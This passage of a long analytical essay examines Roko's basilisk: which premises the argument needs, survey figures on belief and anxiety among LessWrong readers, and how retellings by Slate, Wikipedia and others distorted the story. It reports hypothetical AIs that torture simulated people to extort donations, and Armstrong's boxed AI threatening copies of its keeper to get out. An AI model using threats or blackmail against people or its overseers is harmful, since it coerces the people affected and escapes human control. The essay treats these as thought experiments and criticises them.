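RationalWiki's editors go further and claim that the punishment then becomes irrelevant. That doesn't follow, because people also care about others. Tom Carmody, for example, bought Robert Sheckley's works to protect puppies. If the copy can suffer, torturing it is bad whoever it is, just as torturing a stranger would be.

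But concern for another being makes this a different threat, in which the AI holds a hostage. The hostage could be any simulated stranger and doesn't have to resemble the donor. The donor must also consider everyone else the money could help, and whether paying would encourage more hostage-taking. This threat doesn't produce the special dread of Roko's scenario, in which readers feared for themselves.

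The editors suggest treating Yudkowsky's view of identity as an arbitrary and unwise choice, because it gives power to anyone who can make copies. They compare simulated torture to sticking pins in a voodoo doll, which hurts only people who believe in it. Someone who thinks the view is true can't drop it just because it is inconvenient, but they can still refuse to be blackmailed, whether the AI threatens them or a copy.

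How much depends on the premise varies with the version of the argument:

| Version | Does it need copies? | Must the person care about a copy? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The AI punishes people who are still alive | No, although it may use a model to predict them | No |
| The AI punishes people who died before it existed | Yes, accurate ones | Yes, as themselves or as another being |
| The AI clones a living person and tortures the clone | Yes | Yes, as themselves or as another being |
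| Armstrong's boxed AI threatens copies of its keeper | Yes, conscious ones that cannot tell they are copies | No, because the keeper may already be one |

Doubts about personal identity therefore defeat much of the popular story but don't affect the central passage of Roko's post. A reader who expected to live until the Singularity could reject all of Yudkowsky's beliefs about copies and still fear the punishment.

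## Who believed the argument and who was distressed by it

There is good evidence that the idea badly upset a few people, but much less that anyone accepted Roko's conclusion and changed their life because of it. Accounts of the affair often count readers who feared the punishment as believers, though people can be frightened by an argument they think is wrong. These accounts also often include people who only suspected that some other version might work, or who avoided the subject just in case.

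### Who accepted the argument

Roko came closest to believing the argument. In a comment dated 24 July 2010, he asked for a public promise, on behalf of CEV, not to apply negative incentives "in this case". He almost certainly would not have asked if he had thought the danger was imaginary. But he later estimated the chance of punishment at 1 in 500, so he thought it was unlikely, though still too large a risk to accept.

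Some people who replied to Roko seem to have accepted part of his reasoning. According to RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk*, the commenters who complained about having read the post believed that a future AI would now punish them even more for knowing about it and failing to give everything. The article gives no count of these commenters, and it also describes extensive refutations in the comments.

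Rob Bensinger, posting as RobbBB, wrote in 2015 that other commenters had promptly rejected Roko's basic points and that not much had come of them. He complained that a journalist had described LessWrong's users as freaked out without establishing how many of them, if any, believed the argument. Gwern, a regular user, had a similar impression, quoted in LessWrong's wiki article *Roko's basilisk*: "Only a few LWers seem to take the basilisk very seriously." Gwern also found it funny that people who knew nobody affected spoke so confidently about who was affected and how. In 2014 another user guessed that fewer than ten people who knew the argument believed it, and that a larger number avoided it because of Yudkowsky's reaction.

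The only actual count comes from *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, which covers 3,083 people who filled in an online questionnaire between 24 March and 1 May 2016. The "diaspora" was the many readers who had drifted from LessWrong to other blogs. About half of the respondents answered the questions about the basilisk:

| Question | Yes | Qualified yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Is Roko's argument correct? | 75 (5.1%) | 339 (23.1%) thought its conclusions did not apply "for other reasons" | 1,055 (71.8%) |
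| Are thought experiments like it dangerous? | 199 (13%), for reasons of decision theory | 501 (33%), for other reasons only | 809 (53%) |
| Have you ever felt any sort of anxiety about it? | 142 (8.8%) | 189 (11.8%), "only because I worry about everything" | 1,275 (79.4%) |
| Are you worrying about it now? | 29 (1.8%) | 60 (3.7%), for the same reason | 1,522 (94.5%) |

Ingres, the user who analysed the results, was surprised that 75 people called the argument correct. Ingres knew many LessWrong users and was fairly sure that none of them would have done so. Eight of the 75 had also said that they didn't know what the thought experiment was. A few percent of people will agree with almost anything in a poll, out of carelessness or mischief, and ingres wished the survey had also asked whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus, to show how many such people there were. Some believers may have hidden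 their opinion, but few seem to have done so by skipping the questions about the basilisk, since only eight people left blank the one about whether they had heard of it and then answered the question after the section.

The 339 people in the second column rejected Roko's conclusion, so the combined 28 percent in the first two columns overstates how many thought he was right. Those 339 may have thought, as many of the argument's critics do, that it was valid but had a false premise.

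### Who thought a version of it might work

A commenter agreed with Bensinger that essentially nobody accepted Roko's argument exactly as he presented it, but thought this left out half the story, because a lot of LessWrong users had found a similar argument plausible. The commenter's main evidence was that Yudkowsky had banned the discussion when he could have announced that no idea of this kind was dangerous.

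Another user replied that taking a precaution doesn't imply belief. The user said that programmers protect code even when they see no fault in it, and that German nuclear power stations train their office staff to avoid paper cuts. The critic answered that programmers who care about safety also ask many others to test their code, which a ban prevents. That is a fair criticism of the ban, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky thought a working version of the argument was likely. His stated reason was that he couldn't rule one out.

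Other evidence supports the critic's view. Richard Kennaway, a regular user, wrote in the same discussion that the basilisk was plausible. In December 2013, Michael Anissimov, by then MIRI's former advocacy director, wrote that "people are being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously" (quoted in *Roko's basilisk*). Another commenter on Bensinger's post supported a "mild" version, in which a future AI rewards people who helped to make the world safer and punishes nobody. This commenter knew of one other person who had reached the same conclusion independently.

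The survey's question about danger comes closest to measuring this opinion. In response, 199 people gave decision theory as a reason, more than twice as many as called Roko's own argument correct. But a person might think that such ideas deserve caution without finding any particular one plausible. Far more respondents worried about social harm, including 194 who thought only that a cult might use such ideas or that they were dangerous in some similar way, and 253 who thought they made everybody involved look foolish. One person quoted in the discussion of *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis* complained instead that ridicule of Roko's basilisk had stopped most people from thinking about more plausible ideas based on acausal trade.

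Bensinger and his critic therefore disagreed less than it seemed. Very few people accepted Roko's argument, and a larger minority thought that something like it might be dangerous. It is hard to tell whether that minority amounts to "a lot" of users, because the survey was voluntary and took place six years after the post.

### Nightmares and letters

The earliest report of distress is Roko's remark that one person at SIAI, who wished to remain anonymous, had nightmares about the idea. Readers have sometimes attributed the remark to Yudkowsky because he quoted it at the top of his reply. The person already knew about the idea, so Roko's post cannot have caused the fear.

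The claim that the argument harmed people who read it on LessWrong comes from Yudkowsky's deletion notice. He wrote of damage to "at least some readers" but didn't say how many there were or what had happened to them. Slate later reported him as saying that Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. A critic quoted by West Coast Stat Views repeats that sentence, but neither the notice nor Roko's remark mentions a breakdown.

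RationalWiki's editors are better witnesses to the distress than to most other parts of the story, because distressed readers wrote to them. These readers were obsessed with the idea even though they knew intellectually that it was silly. The editor who started RationalWiki's article on the basilisk said in 2014 that answering them one by one had become impractical, and that none had written since the article appeared. The letters are private, and nobody has published a count. But the editors thought the basilisk was nonsense, so they had little reason to invent people who were afraid of it. The letters are also why the article, which mocks the idea, ends with pages of reassurance.

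A reader in the same 2014 discussion described how someone can be frightened without believing. This reader had always thought the probability of hell ludicrously small, but was disturbed by the sermon on hell in James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*. The novel made the probability *feel* higher, although a story is no evidence. The basilisk may affect people in the same way, particularly those who already tend towards obsessive worry. One user recalled a person "hideously upset" by it and described him as prone to both anxiety and obsession.

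Roko was distressed too. In the comment of 9 December 2010 in which he put the danger at about 1 in 500, he wished he had never followed the link that first led him to transhumanism, the movement to improve human beings through technology, and from there to the Singularity. RationalWiki's editors report that he has since tried to leave LessWrong's ideas behind entirely. His view of the basilisk may have softened before he dismissed it in 2020. Ingres heard second-hand, from a member of a LessWrong chat channel, that Roko had spoken in 2015 of trading with a future superintelligence for rewards as well as punishments.

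### What the anxiety figures can show

In the survey, 331 people, or 20.6 percent, gave one of the two kinds of "yes" when asked whether they had felt any anxiety about the basilisk. The question wasn't about whether the argument was sound, so the result doesn't show that a fifth of respondents believed Roko. It also doesn't show that they suffered, because even a second of anxiety counted as a "yes."

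A separate question about the longest time people had spent worrying is more informative. Of the 804 who gave a length of time, 711 (about 88 percent) chose an hour or less. Ingres gave 93.8 percent, a figure that includes people who had never worried. Twenty-five had worried for a week or more, thirteen of them for at least a month, including four who said years. These numbers are small, but if the answers are honest, a few people suffered lasting distress, which agrees with what RationalWiki's editors learned from their letters.

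More than twice as many people reported spending time worrying about the basilisk as said they had ever felt anxious. Some probably took "worrying about" it to mean thinking about it, so neither total is precise.

These percentages also can't be converted into a share of LessWrong's users, because respondents selected themselves. People fascinated by the idea may have been more likely to answer, while those it hurt most may have left and never seen the questionnaire. Of those who answered a question about their reading, only 13 percent regularly read LessWrong, compared with 64 percent for Slate Star Codex, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander's blog. Among those who knew where they had encountered the argument, only about a fifth named Roko's post and nearly as many named RationalWiki, so the survey mostly records reactions to other people's versions.

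Ingres also compared the answers with respondents' mental health. Autistic respondents were more likely to be anxious about the basilisk, but the increase was much larger among those with anxiety disorders or obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with these conditions are more likely to worry about many things, so this doesn't show that the basilisk made anyone ill.

### What people did about it

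A person who fully accepted Roko's argument, and expected the AI to arrive anyway, would have given away all their disposable income. Nobody is known to have done so for that reason. Bensinger pointed out that articles describing the basilisk as a way to persuade people to donate never named anyone who had used it that way.

The survey gives some support to the suspicion that MIRI benefited all the same. People who called the argument correct were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the institute, as were people who had only worried about it. But the 75 believers reported giving only $6,601 in total, or about $88 each. That was roughly 5 percent of all the money respondents reported giving, in line with the believers' share of the sample. Among those who had worried, the most common gift was $10, which is hard to reconcile with a fear of being tortured for giving less than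 everything. Ingres thought it more likely that people who can worry about the basilisk tend to worry about AI in general, and donate for that reason. One respondent lying about a large gift could also have distorted the figures.

Fear could turn people against the institute instead. In a discussion that quoted Roko's request for a promise, one user wrote that they would rather have the universe turned into paperclips than support SIAI if that meant they might be tortured for ever. Another user said that SIAI had given private assurances that it would go to great lengths to avoid doing anything nasty, and this user believed them. The first user later said they did not suspect SIAI of planning to hurt anyone, but feared that harm might be a side effect. Roko had wanted his readers to respond as this first user did.

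Roko said he was following his own lottery scheme. *Roko's basilisk* reports that some LessWrong users tried to work out how to erase the traces of their lives so that no future AI could reconstruct them. The most common response was probably to avoid the subject, which people might do without believing the argument if they had even a little doubt about their reasons for rejecting it.

### Ziz LaSota

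In 2025 The New York Times reported that Ziz LaSota, a blogger associated with a group known as the Zizians, had been preoccupied with Roko's basilisk. But the blog passage it quoted describes a different fear. LaSota had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture her for as long as the universe lasted.

LaSota feared unfriendly AIs that would punish people for trying to stop them, whereas Roko's AI is benevolent and punishes people for doing too little. Critics of Roko's argument use similar rival AIs to show that such threats could push people toward opposite actions. Both fears depend on the idea that a future AI might punish people for what they did before it existed, so LaSota may well have started from the basilisk. But LaSota's version would have given a believer a reason to give up, rather than to work harder for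 a good outcome as Roko's would.

The quoted sentence is evidence of what LaSota had believed, but it doesn't show that the belief led to any particular act or that others in the group shared it. Anna Salamon, whose estimate of lives saved per dollar had circulated among SIAI's supporters, saw a broader danger when she commented on the group's beliefs. She thought that expecting AI to bring either utopia or everyone's death was already partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

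### What helped people who were anxious

The advice in *Roko's basilisk* begins with counterarguments, including that the threat depends on a long chain of assumptions and that it is useless to threaten someone who ignores the threat. The editors add that decision theories don't bind people, so someone who reaches a terrible conclusion by following one can drop the theory, even without knowing where it went wrong.

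The editors didn't expect arguments to be enough for readers who already knew the idea was silly. They advised those readers to spend time in person with reasonable people they knew, preferably not philosophers, and to talk about something other than LessWrong. If the worry persisted, they recommended a therapist, since therapists often treat anxieties that patients know are unreasonable and will probably have seen scrupulosity, an obsessive fear of having done wrong. No one has tested this advice on people frightened by the basilisk, but the editors reported that others had worked through the same fear and calmed down.

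## How the story changed in the retelling

RationalWiki's editors wrote their article for frightened readers, but it also became the place where many outsiders learned about the argument. Other writers shortened the story, and some added details of their own. The version most people know now differs from the events of July 2010 in five main ways:

| | July 2010 | Common later version |
| --- | --- | --- |
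| Purpose of the argument | SIAI should not build an AI that might punish donors | People should help to build the AI, or pay for it |
| Victims | Potential donors who knew about existential risks and gave less than all their disposable income | Everyone who has heard of the AI and failed to help |
| The AI's motive | To encourage donations that make a good outcome likelier | Revenge |
| Distress | Roko mentioned one person with nightmares, and Yudkowsky mentioned unspecified harm to some readers | Readers had nervous breakdowns |
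| The forum's opinion | Commenters disputed the post until Yudkowsky deleted it | LessWrong's users believed it, which is why he deleted it |

### How a warning became an appeal for money

RationalWiki first mentioned the idea in its general article about LessWrong, when almost nobody else was discussing it in public. By October 2015 the basilisk had its own article, which introduced it as a futurist version of Pascal's wager and "an argument used" to persuade people to accept certain ideas about the Singularity or even donate money. The editors later dropped the claim that people had used the argument this way, but the 2021 text of *Roko's basilisk* still opens by describing the argument as a reason to support such ideas financially. Much further down, it quotes Roko's request that SIAI change the AI's goal, so someone who reads only the introduction gets his purpose backwards.

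In 2015, Bensinger described the mistake as confusing "if P, then Q" with "P, therefore Q", where P is "people build an AI with CEV as its goal" and Q is "the AI punishes those who gave too little". Roko asserted that P might lead to Q, and he argued against P because he found Q intolerable. Later writers took P for granted, concluded that the punishment was coming, and inferred that people had better pay.

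Some retellings made the AI inevitable. Roko described what might happen "if a positive singularity does occur", but RationalWiki's summary calls the superintelligence "hypothetical, but inevitable". *Redux*, a retelling on the science blog Last Word on Nothing, uses almost the same phrase. If nobody can prevent the AI, people can only choose whether to help it. In an episode of the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, the programmer Gilfoyle reasons this way and decides to work on an AI.

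Bensinger found the same reversal in the press. Outer Places wrote that Roko claimed everyone should work to appease an all-powerful AI in case it one day exists. Business Insider took the moral to be that people must help robots improve the world, or the robots will kill them for getting in the way. In Roko's post, the threat of punishment instead applied to donors who gave too little, and people who ignored the problem were promised "fun and plenty."

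Bensinger suggested that the error spread through citogenesis, a term from the web comic xkcd for the way an unsupported claim gains authority as writers copy it from one another. He thought the error mattered because it made the accusation much worse, since using a bad argument to extort money is a serious offence, unlike owning a blog where somebody once posted one.

He was defending the forum, but the record supports him on this point. The mistake was still easy to make. The paragraph RationalWiki quotes includes Roko's remark that a donor could give even more to escape punishment, and Roko meant his lottery scheme to pay for AI research. Roko stated most plainly what he wanted from SIAI in a comment, which Yudkowsky deleted along with everything else.

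LessWrong users could get the story wrong too. One commented under Bensinger's corrections that an AI might use "the arguments of Roko's Basilisk" to get out of its box by threatening to torture billions of simulations of its keeper, which is Armstrong's scenario from February 2010.

### Slate and the premises behind the argument

The ban left reporters with hardly any statements from LessWrong's users about the basilisk. Users were still reluctant to discuss it openly in 2012, when BetaBeat, the New York Observer's technology site, published a feature on New York's futurists. Reporters could still consult RationalWiki, copies of the deleted post and Yudkowsky's comment in capital letters. Bensinger put much of the blame for the resulting "mythology" on LessWrong's moderators.

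Slate published David Auerbach's article on 17 July 2014 under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". The subheading was a question about why "techno-futurists" were so freaked out, which presupposed that they were.

His central claim was narrower than the headline: the idea was dangerous only to someone who accepted all the assumptions behind it, and at least some LessWrong users did. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* takes a similar position, saying that neither LessWrong nor Yudkowsky endorses the basilisk, but that both endorse almost all of its premises.

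Auerbach's claim has some merit, but it fits the few readers who were badly frightened better than the forum as a whole. Yudkowsky had argued that a superintelligence was coming, that decision theory should link agents across time, and that people should care about a copy of themselves as they care about themselves. A reader who had accepted all three ideas was far more vulnerable to Roko's argument than a stranger. But the argument also depends on an AI that is willing to torture donors and on donors who can predict it in enough detail, and Yudkowsky rejected both assumptions. Someone could therefore agree with everything he had taught and consistently reject Roko's conclusion.

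Auerbach also had a complaint that doesn't depend on anyone believing the argument. He said he worried less about the basilisk than about people who think they have risen above ordinary morality, and he distrusted the mixture of messianic ambition, certainty and money that he saw around Yudkowsky. His suggestion that believing in the basilisk might be a "referendum on autism" was much weaker. Bensinger took it to mean that many users accepted Roko's reasoning because they were autistic, and pointed out that Auerbach had not shown that they accepted it.

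Other writers dropped the distinction between the premises and the conclusion. According to LessWrong's wiki article, *Roko's basilisk*, sites such as RationalWiki spread the assumption that Yudkowsky had banned the topic because users accepted the argument, and critics then cited the basilisk as evidence against the forum. The article says these critics had no evidence that users accepted the argument apart from the moderation itself, but acknowledges that the ban made better evidence hard to collect.

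An exchange under the post at Last Word on Nothing shows how natural it was to infer from the ban that Yudkowsky believed in the basilisk. A reader objected that he did not take it seriously, and had banned it because some people did and were affected by it. The blogger replied that these statements were inconsistent, since he either took it seriously as an information hazard or he didn't, but apologised in case she had misrepresented him. The statements are compatible, because someone can take precautions against an idea without believing it, but a blogger working from Yudkowsky's July 2010 comment could hardly be expected to see that.

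The deletion also produced a conspiracy theory. In 2015 a newcomer to LessWrong doubted that anyone intelligent would try to suppress an idea so clumsily, and proposed that Yudkowsky had wanted the publicity. The newcomer was applying a rule from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, that you can understand a plot by assuming its outcome was intended and asking who benefited. Bensinger answered that successful secret plots are very rare outside fiction, and that angry people in a hurry often make bad decisions.

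### One person's nightmares

Roko's sentence about the person with nightmares was later attributed to Yudkowsky, who had copied it to the top of his comment before beginning his own reply with "I don't usually talk like this". The forum's layout showed where the quotation ended, but *Roko's basilisk*, on the science news site IFLScience, ran the two passages together inside one pair of quotation marks and attributed both to Yudkowsky. He therefore seems to be reporting the nightmares himself, as the reason for his outburst. Michael Blackbourn's novels about the affair merge the two men into one character, called Roko.

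The number of victims and the seriousness of their symptoms also grew:

| When | Where | Who was affected | What happened to them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2010 | Roko's post | One person at SIAI | Terrible nightmares |
| July 2010 | Yudkowsky's deletion notice | "At least some readers" | Psychological damage |
| 2012 | BetaBeat | A reader, according to rumour | A nervous breakdown |
| July 2014 | Slate | Several LessWrong users | Nightmares, and "the point of breakdown" |
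| About 2021 | Wikipedia's article on LessWrong | Some readers | Nervous breakdowns |

BetaBeat labelled the story of the breakdowns a rumour. Slate attributed a stronger version to Yudkowsky, and Wikipedia then gave the breakdowns as his reason for the ban. A reader who saw this asked LessWrong whether it was true, and wondered what it implied about the mental health of "a seemingly significant portion" of the community.

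A former Wikipedia administrator looked into the claim and concluded that it was a garbled version of Roko's sentence about one person. The administrator also said that none of the three sources in Wikipedia's footnotes supported it, which goes too far, because Slate's sentence comes close. But nobody in the discussion could produce an original statement by Yudkowsky that mentioned a breakdown. One user who had been on the forum in 2010 thought it quite likely that somebody had said something similar then. The deletion notice probably contributed too, since it referred to readers in the plural and didn't specify the damage.

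The same discussion brought a reply from someone whom a LessWrong user had contacted privately and believed to be the person Roko had mentioned. This person said they had been anxious about acausal blackmail, timeless decision theory and the possibility of living in a simulation, both before and during their time as a visiting fellow at SIAI in 2009 and 2010, but that the basilisk in particular had not been the cause. They said they had never had what they would call a nervous breakdown, that an observer would have noticed little unusual, and that the anxieties had faded about a decade earlier.

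If this account is genuine, the person best known as a victim of Roko's basilisk was not harmed by it. The account leaves open whether this person had thought of Roko's particular scenario before Roko posted it, and it has no bearing on the other readers who wrote to RationalWiki for help.

### Corrections in Wikipedia

Wikipedia's separate article on the basilisk also changed. Its 2024 text reported nightmares and breakdowns, but by 2026 the introduction said that reports of panicked users were "later dismissed as exaggerations or inconsequential". The newer text also attributes the report of nightmares to Roko, and it cites Bensinger for the point that Roko was arguing against building such an AI.

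These are improvements, but the new wording overcorrects. Some reports were exaggerated, but a few readers really were distressed, and readers can't tell which reports were wrong from a general statement that others dismissed them.

The 2026 text is also too favorable to Yudkowsky in one respect. It says he rejected the idea when he read the post because a friendly AI would have no incentive to carry out the punishment, but he made that argument on Reddit in 2014. In his angry comment of July 2010, he warned readers that thinking about blackmailers in enough detail could *give* them an incentive. Older accounts used that comment to show that he believed Roko.

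One of the oldest changes, which no correction has removed, concerns whom the AI threatens. Roko's passage is about potential donors and their disposable income, but in the 2026 text the AI still threatens everyone who heard of it beforehand and failed to "work tirelessly" to create it.

### The xkcd dispute

On 21 November 2014, the webcomic xkcd brought the basilisk to a large audience. The comic was about the AI-box experiment and showed an AI that wanted to stay in its box. It mentioned the basilisk only in its hover text, which joked about a future AI that would torment everyone who had failed to make fun of the people worried about Roko's basilisk.

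Yudkowsky responded on Reddit's xkcd forum with a long attack on RationalWiki, which the comic had not mentioned. A moderator removed the thread, told him to keep his "personal vendetta" out of the forum, and deleted most of the replies. Yudkowsky's comment, which explained the deleted post, was also deleted, so readers who came from the comic could not read it for a while. It later reappeared in an edited form, along with much of the discussion.

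His supporters on LessWrong were exasperated. In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, one complained that he had written twelve paragraphs about RationalWiki when nobody had brought it up. Another drafted a cheerful apology for him, admitting that he had overreacted and that everyone else had then overreacted to him. A third proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI, reasoning that people would stop mocking a group that could laugh at itself. One user disagreed with them and thought he should state the facts, regardless of the effect on his reputation.

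A user called IlyaShpitser gave the most practical advice, suggesting a simple message that non-experts could follow. It would say that the deletion was an overreaction, that removing material that makes some people anxious is reasonable, and that there is serious research behind the thought experiment, just as there is quantum mechanics behind Schrödinger's cat. He advised against phrases such as "Newcomb-like problems", which he thought about ten people in the world understood.

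It would not have been obvious where to send such a message. A web search for LessWrong and the basilisk returned RationalWiki's article first, and nothing from Yudkowsky or the forum on the first page. Some of the regret was about the comic. It had introduced a huge audience to the problem of containing a superintelligent AI, but people were talking about the basilisk.

A former member of LessWrong's Facebook group also described a second round of moderation in the thread. The user said that a number of people had been thrown out without warning a few months earlier, and that several of them, including this user, had taken part in discussions of the Slate article. Yudkowsky replied that he had banned everyone whose comments he thought were stupid, because the group was giving people a terrible impression, and that those who mocked the basilisk were only some of them. Even if that was his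 only motive, the timing suggested to outsiders that the subject was still forbidden.

### Grimes and Elon Musk

The Canadian musician Grimes treated the idea as a joke from the start. Her 2015 video for "Flesh Without Blood" has a character called Rococo Basilisk, a pun on the ornate style of 18th-century France. Grimes described her as doomed to eternal torture by an AI, "but she's also kind of like Marie Antoinette". In 2018 the entrepreneur Elon Musk, whom Roko's original post had mentioned, tweeted the same pun and got in touch with her. She said he was the first person in three years to understand the joke, and they began a relationship.

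Their romance gave the press a new reason to explain the basilisk. In May 2018, Vice published a guide to it, crediting the thought experiment in the headline with bringing the couple together. Grimes returned to it in her song "We Appreciate Power". According to the song's publicity material, future AI "overlords" would see that anyone who listened had supported their message, and would be less likely to delete that person's offspring.

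Almost nothing of Roko's argument remains in that joke. The demand has fallen from all of a donor's disposable income to a few minutes of listening, the benevolent singleton has become a group of tyrants, and the punishment falls on the listener's children. The joke was publicity for a pop song, not a summary of a forum post, but it probably reached far more people than the post or any of the corrections did. It also shows which parts of the story were easiest to remember: an AI in the future, a list of those who had helped, and a penalty for everyone else.

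### From a benevolent AI to a vengeful god

The word "basilisk" changed meaning as the story was retold. In Langford's story a basilisk is an image that kills the viewer, and on LessWrong it was the idea that might harm whoever thought about it. In later accounts, it is usually the AI. Chivers, as quoted by West Coast Stat Views, writes of "the Basilisk" offering people a bargain in which anyone who works to bring it about as fast as possible will escape billions of subjective years of torture. This usage made it harder to remember that Roko's AI was supposed to be the good outcome.

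The punishments also became more extreme. Last Word on Nothing describes a perfect simulation tortured for eternity, and mentions variants in which the AI invents time travel and abducts its victims from the past. Time travel would make acausal blackmail unnecessary, because the AI could threaten people directly.

The blogger at West Coast Stat Views completed the change in July 2026 by reducing the basilisk to a story about a vengeful God, a being that brings people back to life and punishes them for ever "for making it angry". Roko's AI punishes people because the expectation of punishment would have raised more money, and anger plays no part in his passage. That may be a worse reason to torture someone than anger, but objections to revenge don't apply to it.

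Other versions of the comparison with religion are much better than this one. RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* suggests that the article makes more sense if readers mentally replace "artificial intelligence" with "God" and "acausal trade" with "prayer". Beth Singler, an anthropologist then at the Faraday Institute for Science and Religion, developed the comparison in *Roko’s Basilisk or Pascal’s?* (2018). She treats the episode as a case of implicit religion, meaning commitments that take a religious form among people who don't regard themselves as religious.

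Singler argues that LessWrong's users wanted to perfect human rationality and held up religion as an example of what to avoid, yet produced a story with religious features. It had a judge of enormous power, a hell for people who had known what was right and failed to do it, and reasoning close to Pascal's wager. She also looks at how the community reacted, and at its expectation that the Singularity would be a being with its own purposes. She thinks this matters beyond one forum because people commonly assume that AI is a secular field.

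Her material is largely what people wrote online. She cites RationalWiki's copy of the post, a screenshot of Yudkowsky's 2010 comment, his later remarks on Reddit and LessWrong, the Slate article, and a critical blog post by Chris Hallquist. She also cites two 2015 threads from a Reddit forum devoted to the basilisk, with titles about slaying it or revealing its flaw. These are good sources for how the story affected people who encountered it after it became famous. They are much less useful for finding out what LessWrong's users thought in July 2010, and they can't show how many of those users believed any of it.

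Singler also calls the AI the "Singularity", which makes the parallel with God look closer than it was in Roko's post. Roko used that word for an event, and "singleton" for the agent that might emerge from it. His readers expected a powerful agent, so her comparison still holds, but it applies to the singleton.

The story's religious form also doesn't settle whether the argument is sound or whether the AI would have a reason to punish anyone. Any threat from a powerful, unseen being will resemble hell, whether its author borrowed it from Christianity or derived it from a decision theory. Singler can show that a group that called itself secular told a story with a familiar religious form, and that this form helps to explain why the story spread.

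By 2025 and 2026, critics were using the basilisk mainly to discredit larger claims about AI. West Coast Stat Views quotes Carl Brown of Internet of Bugs, who presents it as a sign of the "crazy" beneath current warnings about superintelligence. He connects it to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Brown concedes that the basilisk has many versions and that some people who fear AI accept none of them, but he still calls it a belief and repeats Slate's sentence about nightmares and breakdowns. This is a weak objection to the book, because someone else wrote the post some fifteen years earlier and Yudkowsky has publicly rejected its conclusion.

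Brown's other point is better. He thinks that people outside the field who hear the story, even with a warning not to take it seriously, come away imagining an AI powerful enough to bring back the dead and torture them. The story can have this effect even if nobody believes it, but only in its popular version, because in the central passage of Roko's post the AI doesn't bring anyone back from the dead.
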